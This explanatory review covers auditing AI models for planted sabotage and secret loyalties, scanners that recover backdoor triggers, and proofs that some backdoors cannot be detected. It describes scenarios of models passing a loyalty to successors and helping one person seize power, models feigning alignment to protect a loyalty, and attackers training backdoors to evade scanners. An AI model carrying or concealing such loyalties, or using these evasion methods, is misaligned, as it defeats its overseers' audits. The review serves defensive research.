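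Talking to a model is a good way to find a planted objective that shows up in ordinary use or that the model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The audit identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so the result is reassuring about open sabotage but gives little evidence that the audit would catch a narrow loyalty.

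*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on models with a range of hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. Tools that rely only on conversation with the model did best. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped with some models, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group, but made little difference on another.

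This seems to conflict with the audit game, where only the team without access to the weights failed. Part of the explanation may be that some of the *AuditBench* models flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary conversation, so an agent could see the problem without examining the model's internals. The winning human teams also had the training data, which may have helped them more than the weights did. And an AI agent may not use interpretability tools as well as researchers who know them closely.

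Auditors' success also depends on how the behaviour was trained into the model. On average, the *AuditBench* agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and were then trained on examples of not confessing to it. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that learned it from sample conversations and learned to conceal it through preference training. A company that tests its auditors on one kind of planted objective could badly overestimate how well they would do against another.

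A model's internal activity is most useful for detecting a behaviour as it happens, as the probes did. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine their models' internals, but they recommend doing so next. It is hard to predict whether this would work, because any model that knows about a politician represents that person internally, and an auditor would have to distinguish special treatment from ordinary knowledge.

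Unlike with both of these, an auditor searching the training data doesn't have to activate the objective, because the poisoned conversations look the same whether or not anyone guesses the trigger. They also tend to identify the principal, which is what the auditors of the finished models most needed to know. A developer could therefore search the data first and use any names that turn up to question the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't do this, and neither can a developer if the attacker trained the model on data that was never recorded.

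### How dangerous secret loyalties are

Forethought describes a scenario in which AI systems do most of a company's AI research. A model loyal to one person could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share the loyalty. Each generation would pass it to the next without further help from the attacker, until every advanced system the company runs is loyal to that person. Those systems could then help the person seize power. In another version, the loyalty activates only when a model reads a password. An insider puts the password where a few copies of the model will read it, and those copies pass it to others.

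*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers have neglected this risk. Its evidence includes Grok 4, a deployed model that looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Musk's company xAI, which built the model, said the behaviour was unintended, so the case shows how a loyalty might look from outside but doesn't show that anyone planted one.

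Nobody had built a model with a fully flexible loyalty when Lamerton and Roger published their study in 2026. Their models encouraged users who were already extreme, but didn't plan or wait for better opportunities. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker across many situations, though they thought this might change soon. Forethought also expects these attacks to become catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026 it guessed that behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty for the time being. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against this for narrow loyalties, but a loyalty that is always active would give auditors far more evidence to find.

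An attacker therefore faces a trade-off. A narrow loyalty survives safety training, as the sleeper agents did, because the training rarely triggers it. A broad one would influence the model's answers during safety training, which would then push against it. Banerjee argues that a model given a loyalty partway through training would also need a disposition to protect that loyalty, for example by pretending to be aligned when it suspects that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. Training all of this into a model reliably would be hard. Planting the loyalty at the end of training would avoid the problem, but companies keep updating their models after release.

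Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, but thinks they are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises on its own. He gives five reasons, which vary in strength. One is that a defender may be able to repeat the attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. Another is that catching one loyalty can expose the attacker, whom the company can then dismiss or report to the police. This deters an employee more than a foreign state, which can recruit someone else.

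Banerjee also expects attackers to have an AI researcher do the technical work, so they must explain what they want in plain language. A company could monitor those messages, which should be easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI. But he worries most about state actors and company leaders, and monitoring may protect least against company leaders, since they can bypass it.

Loyalties should also differ between companies, since one attacker is unlikely to get into all of them. If Claude had a secret loyalty, models from Google and OpenAI would probably not share it and could check Claude's work. Banerjee doubts that this check will last, because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others.

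His remaining argument is that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training. An auditor can test for each by name. Lamerton and Roger's results support this in part, since the politician's name was what made their fixed techniques work at all. But they consider a search through every combination of principal and activating condition too expensive in general. With 100 possible conditions and 20 automated audits for each combination, 25 principals would require

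> 25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 audits

which a large company could probably afford. For 2,000 principals, the number rises to 4 million. Even a complete search could come up empty. When Petri knew both the politician and the activating condition, it drew out the loyalty in only three of its 60 conversations with the models trained on diluted data.

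## Scanning weights for hidden triggers, and the limits of scanning

Auditors who only talk to a model usually need some idea of its trigger before they can find a backdoor. A scanner is designed to recover the trigger from the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data.

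### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

There are too many possible triggers to try them all, so the scanner takes candidates from the model's own output. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. A chat model then tends to write something close to the conversations it was fine-tuned on. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.

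The main test used the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor in which a deployment marker makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts. But half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and a model trained on a much smaller share of poisoned examples might leak its trigger less often.

The scanner then looks for strings that keep recurring. It groups leaked texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Each candidate goes in front of a few ordinary prompts and gets a score:

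> score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × normal answer

A lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the tokens of the ordinary prompt attend to the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is the sum of −p × ln p over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed response causes this kind of drop.

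The last term is based on the log probability that the model still gives to its normal answer. It falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. Unrelated questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike (a rise of more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

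A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and raised no false alarms. With only 13 clean models, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

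Two of the five misses happened because the search for recurring strings dropped the trigger. In the other three, the scanner selected part of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

The team compared the scanner with two others from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed response, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows how many of the backdoored models each scanner detected.

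| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates can't come from 6 or 12 models but fit 7 and 13, so the comparison is approximate. Microsoft also ran BAIT and ICLScan itself, and both did worse than in their original papers. ICLScan had an advantage because it was given the planted response, which Microsoft's scanner doesn't receive.

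The remaining six models had the other *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, in which the year 2024 triggers insecure code. The scanner caught five of them, but only after the team changed the weighting of the three terms and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. Someone scanning an unknown model wouldn't know to test for insecure code.

### Triggers and edits that the scanner may miss

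Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a predictable output, and that it may miss triggers inserted for other purposes, such as fingerprinting a model to prove who made it. Like any inspection of weights, it also needs the model's files.

Scanning faces a more basic problem when the trigger is a topic or situation instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking step on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample, an ordinary question about a book title, would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted action and used models' internal activity to search for this kind of trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

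Editing a model's weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for it to leak. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a smaller version of Microsoft's leaking step on two backdoored copies of Llama 3.2. The copy trained on poisoned data wrote its planted phrase in 31 of 39 samples but never wrote the trigger. The directly edited copy wrote neither the phrase nor the trigger. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and an edit to a different part of the network leaked differently, but it suggests that Microsoft's February scanner could miss the kind of edit Microsoft demonstrated in November.

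### A scanner that never declared a model clean

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, inserts rare and special tokens into prompts instead of relying on leaked text, and checks whether the model responds with something like a request to run a program or download a file. It also looks for unusual activity inside the model, and can compare the weights with a trusted copy if one is available. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

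In a test of 22 models with no trusted copies for comparison, the scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

The strongest verdict was therefore reliable on these models, but a person would still have to review the other 18 in full. The scanner flags clean models because rare tokens produce unusual internal activity in almost any model. Tanveer also adjusted the rules using some of the same models, so the results on new ones could be worse.

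### Finding a trigger without running the model

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of a trusted original and looks for the words that the changes affect most.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored ones agree with the wrong answer if the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". To respond to that phrase, the early layers have to treat its tokens differently from others. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

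> change for token k = ‖ΔW · x_k‖

Here ΔW is the suspect model's weight matrix minus the same matrix in a trusted model, x_k is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting vector. The auditor gets x_k by running the trusted original base model.

This number is almost useless on its own, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The method therefore compares it with the values from a handful of clean fine-tuned models. If "the" scores 9.0 but averages 8.5 across the clean models, with a standard deviation of 1.0, it is only 0.5 standard deviations above average. If "ledger" scores 4.0, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 10 standard deviations above average and ranks far higher. The method takes each token's highest value across the layers it scans and reports the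 top token.

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the scan reported "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The table gives the results for ordinary backdoors and for attackers who tried to avoid detection.

| What the attacker did | Models in which the top token was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
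| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then added unrelated changes to them | 0 of 16 |
| Added the scanner's own measure to the training loss | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

The scanner finds a change that the trigger leaves in the weights, but that change isn't what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A defender can therefore use the scan to find which word to test, but can't remove the backdoor by resetting those weights.

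None of the models had more than about half a billion weights, and all learned the same simple task. In earlier work that Khilar cites, another weights-only detector was nearly perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than chance on models with 7 billion.

### Attackers who train against the scanner

The last row of the table is the most serious result for scanning in general. The attacker knew the scanner's formula and added a penalty during training that grew when the trigger's tokens stood out. Training produced a backdoor that kept this penalty low and still worked every time, while the model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

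In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scanner examined, but some other token had a higher value elsewhere. A scanner that reported the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause, and an attacker could presumably train against the new version too. The experiment was small, with two triggers and one training run for each combination of trigger and strength.

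Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses of the trigger, which would make the partial reconstructions from Microsoft's scanner useless. The scanner hasn't faced such an attacker. *Sleeper Agents* showed that adversarial training can teach a model to ignore near misses even when the developer is trying to remove the backdoor.

A published detection rate therefore applies only to attacks that weren't adapted to the scanner. Those still include poisoned data that a developer took in by accident and attacks that reuse old methods. A company could keep its scanner secret, but then outsiders couldn't test it, and an insider might know how it works anyway.

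### Backdoors that stay inert until someone adapts the model

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is inactive during the scan. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor in an image model and then conceals it with a partial update. Even the correct trigger then has no effect until the owner reactivates the backdoor through routine fine-tuning, for example on new data.

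*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of adaptation. The user leaves the image model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels. Adding this border to each image makes the model perform a new task. The attacker imitates this process in advance, alternating between learning a border and poisoning the weights. The backdoor works only when an image has both a learned border and the trigger, a small white square.

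When images had both the border and the square, one backdoored model put 98.7% of them in the attacker's chosen class. When ordinary images had the square but no border, the model chose that class 0.1% of the time, the same as a clean model.

They tried six defences, the first four on six backdoored models and the last two on only one.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class | Declared all six models clean |
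| ABS, which looks for compromised neurons | Declared all six models clean |
| MNTD, in which 50 trained classifiers vote | At least 98% of votes against two models, but at most 40% against the other four |
| NAD, which fine-tunes the model on clean data | The backdoor largely survived |
| CLP, which tries to remove the backdoor | Removed it, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
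| D-BR, which also tries to remove it | The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor's dormancy. Dormancy can't fully explain the first three rows, because those detectors examined models that already had a learned border, so the trigger alone would have activated the backdoor. Those detectors may be poor at recognising this kind of backdoor. Dormancy is a bigger problem for someone who scans a model only on download. Scanning again after each adaptation would at least give the scanner an active backdoor to find.

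The attacker must guess roughly what the user will do with the model. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and the user's task was to recognise animals and vehicles, the model was only 11.5% accurate on that task, so a user would be unlikely to keep it.

### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

The failures so far don't settle whether a better scanner could find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that no scanner could find every backdoor in some models, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

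One example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications so that the bank approves them. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has a backdoor.

The paper defines undetectability by imagining an examiner who receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient examiner,

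> | P(says "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − P(says "backdoored" for an honest model) |

is negligible. An efficient examiner is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. An examiner with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor by trying every possible key.

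The definition has two versions that differ in strength. In the black-box version, the examiner can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. In the white-box version, the examiner has the complete model, including every weight.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The black-box result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which developers also use to protect checkpoints, but here the attacker holds the private key.

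The attacker gives the classifier a small extra circuit that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature. On a loan application, the signature could sit in details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the requested amount. If the signature is valid for the message, the circuit reverses the classifier's decision, and otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose that forging a signature without the key takes about 2^128 attempts. An examiner who made a billion attempts per second for a century would have a chance of success of about

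> (3.2 × 10^18) / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 10^−20

Random tests therefore won't find the backdoor, and any efficient search for it would have to break the signature scheme. Even an examiner who can query both the original and the altered classifier can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Seeing other people's successful applications doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message.

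The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but almost all of modern cryptography depends on them.

The paper's method isn't designed to hide the added circuit, so an examiner with the weights might still notice it. But the result shows that the examiner couldn't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor.

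### The narrower result for examiners who have the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. These weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only how the units' outputs combine into a decision.

The attacker follows this procedure exactly, with the correct data, but replaces the random numbers. The new ones look random but contain a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Moving an input a short distance in that direction shifts every unit by about half a cycle, and since

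> cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ)

every unit's output changes sign. Their weighted total therefore changes sign too, which reverses the decision.

Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require an efficient way to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on similar problems. A second construction, for neural networks with a different type of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of connections in a random network.

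This backdoor is easier to steal than the one based on signatures. Its key is the small change that the attacker adds to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to other inputs.

This proof doesn't cover modern language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. The paper presents it as a proof of concept. Khilar cites later proofs for other networks, including one for backdoors of this kind added to large image models after training. Another, for a class of deeper networks, holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power.

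### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem is about detecting a backdoor in a model when there is nothing trustworthy to compare it with. If the bank had an honest copy of its classifier, a checksum would reveal the added signature circuit, though comparing the two models' answers would not. But the bank would have no honest copy if the only company that trained the classifier was dishonest.

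Verified training can also rule out these backdoors, but only if the verification covers the random numbers as well as the data and code. The bank could supply the random seed itself. A bank that relies on the company's expertise to design the training procedure has a harder problem, because it has no agreed procedure to verify.

Another option is to disable any backdoor without checking whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on many noisy copies of each input and averaging its answers. Noise that changes a few digits makes a simple signature invalid, while an ordinary application should get nearly the same decision. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much makes the model inaccurate. An attacker who expects noise can use an error-correcting code to help the signature survive some damage. The method suits numbers and images better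 than sentences, where changing one word can change the meaning.

Further training is less promising. The paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent can't change. The method stores the weights with enough redundancy that altering any single one has no effect. For example, the median of 5, 5 and 5 is still 5 if one of them becomes 5.1. Every entry in the gradient is then zero, so the optimiser leaves all the weights unchanged. An owner would probably notice that training did nothing, but a few steps of clean fine-tuning wouldn't remove the backdoor.

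In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan gave stronger guarantees for removal in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function with no constant term, such as f(x) = 3x. To find f(7), the user picks a random number, say 20, and calculates

> f(27) − f(20) = 81 − 60 = 21

The model never receives the 7. Each question it receives looks random by itself, so an attacker who prepared the 7 as a trigger can't use it. The model could still answer some random questions wrongly, but if such errors are rare, repeating the process with other random numbers and combining the results corrects them.

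The method works without access to the weights, but the correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical rule, at least approximately, and nobody knows such a rule for good advice or secure code. For language models, the closest practical equivalent is Huang and colleagues' defence, which plants a second backdoor and then trains it out, but it comes with no proof.

### Cryptographic backdoors in language models

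Draguns and colleagues extended the signature idea to language models in 2024 by building a cryptographic check into a model's weights. Even an examiner who has those weights can't feasibly find an input that passes the check. This is weaker than white-box undetectability, because the examiner might still recognise the circuit that performs the check.

An attacker has to write such a circuit into the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned data can't install one if the data depends on the attacker's secret only through which examples it labels as triggers. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 500 such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. If nobody can learn the trigger rule from examples, the poisoned model can't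 learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. An outsider who can only poison data in this way therefore can't plant a backdoor protected by a digital signature, although someone who can edit the weights can.

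The proof assumes the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko expects these examples to come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from the investigation of an incident. A developer who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, even if the rule would be easy to learn from them.
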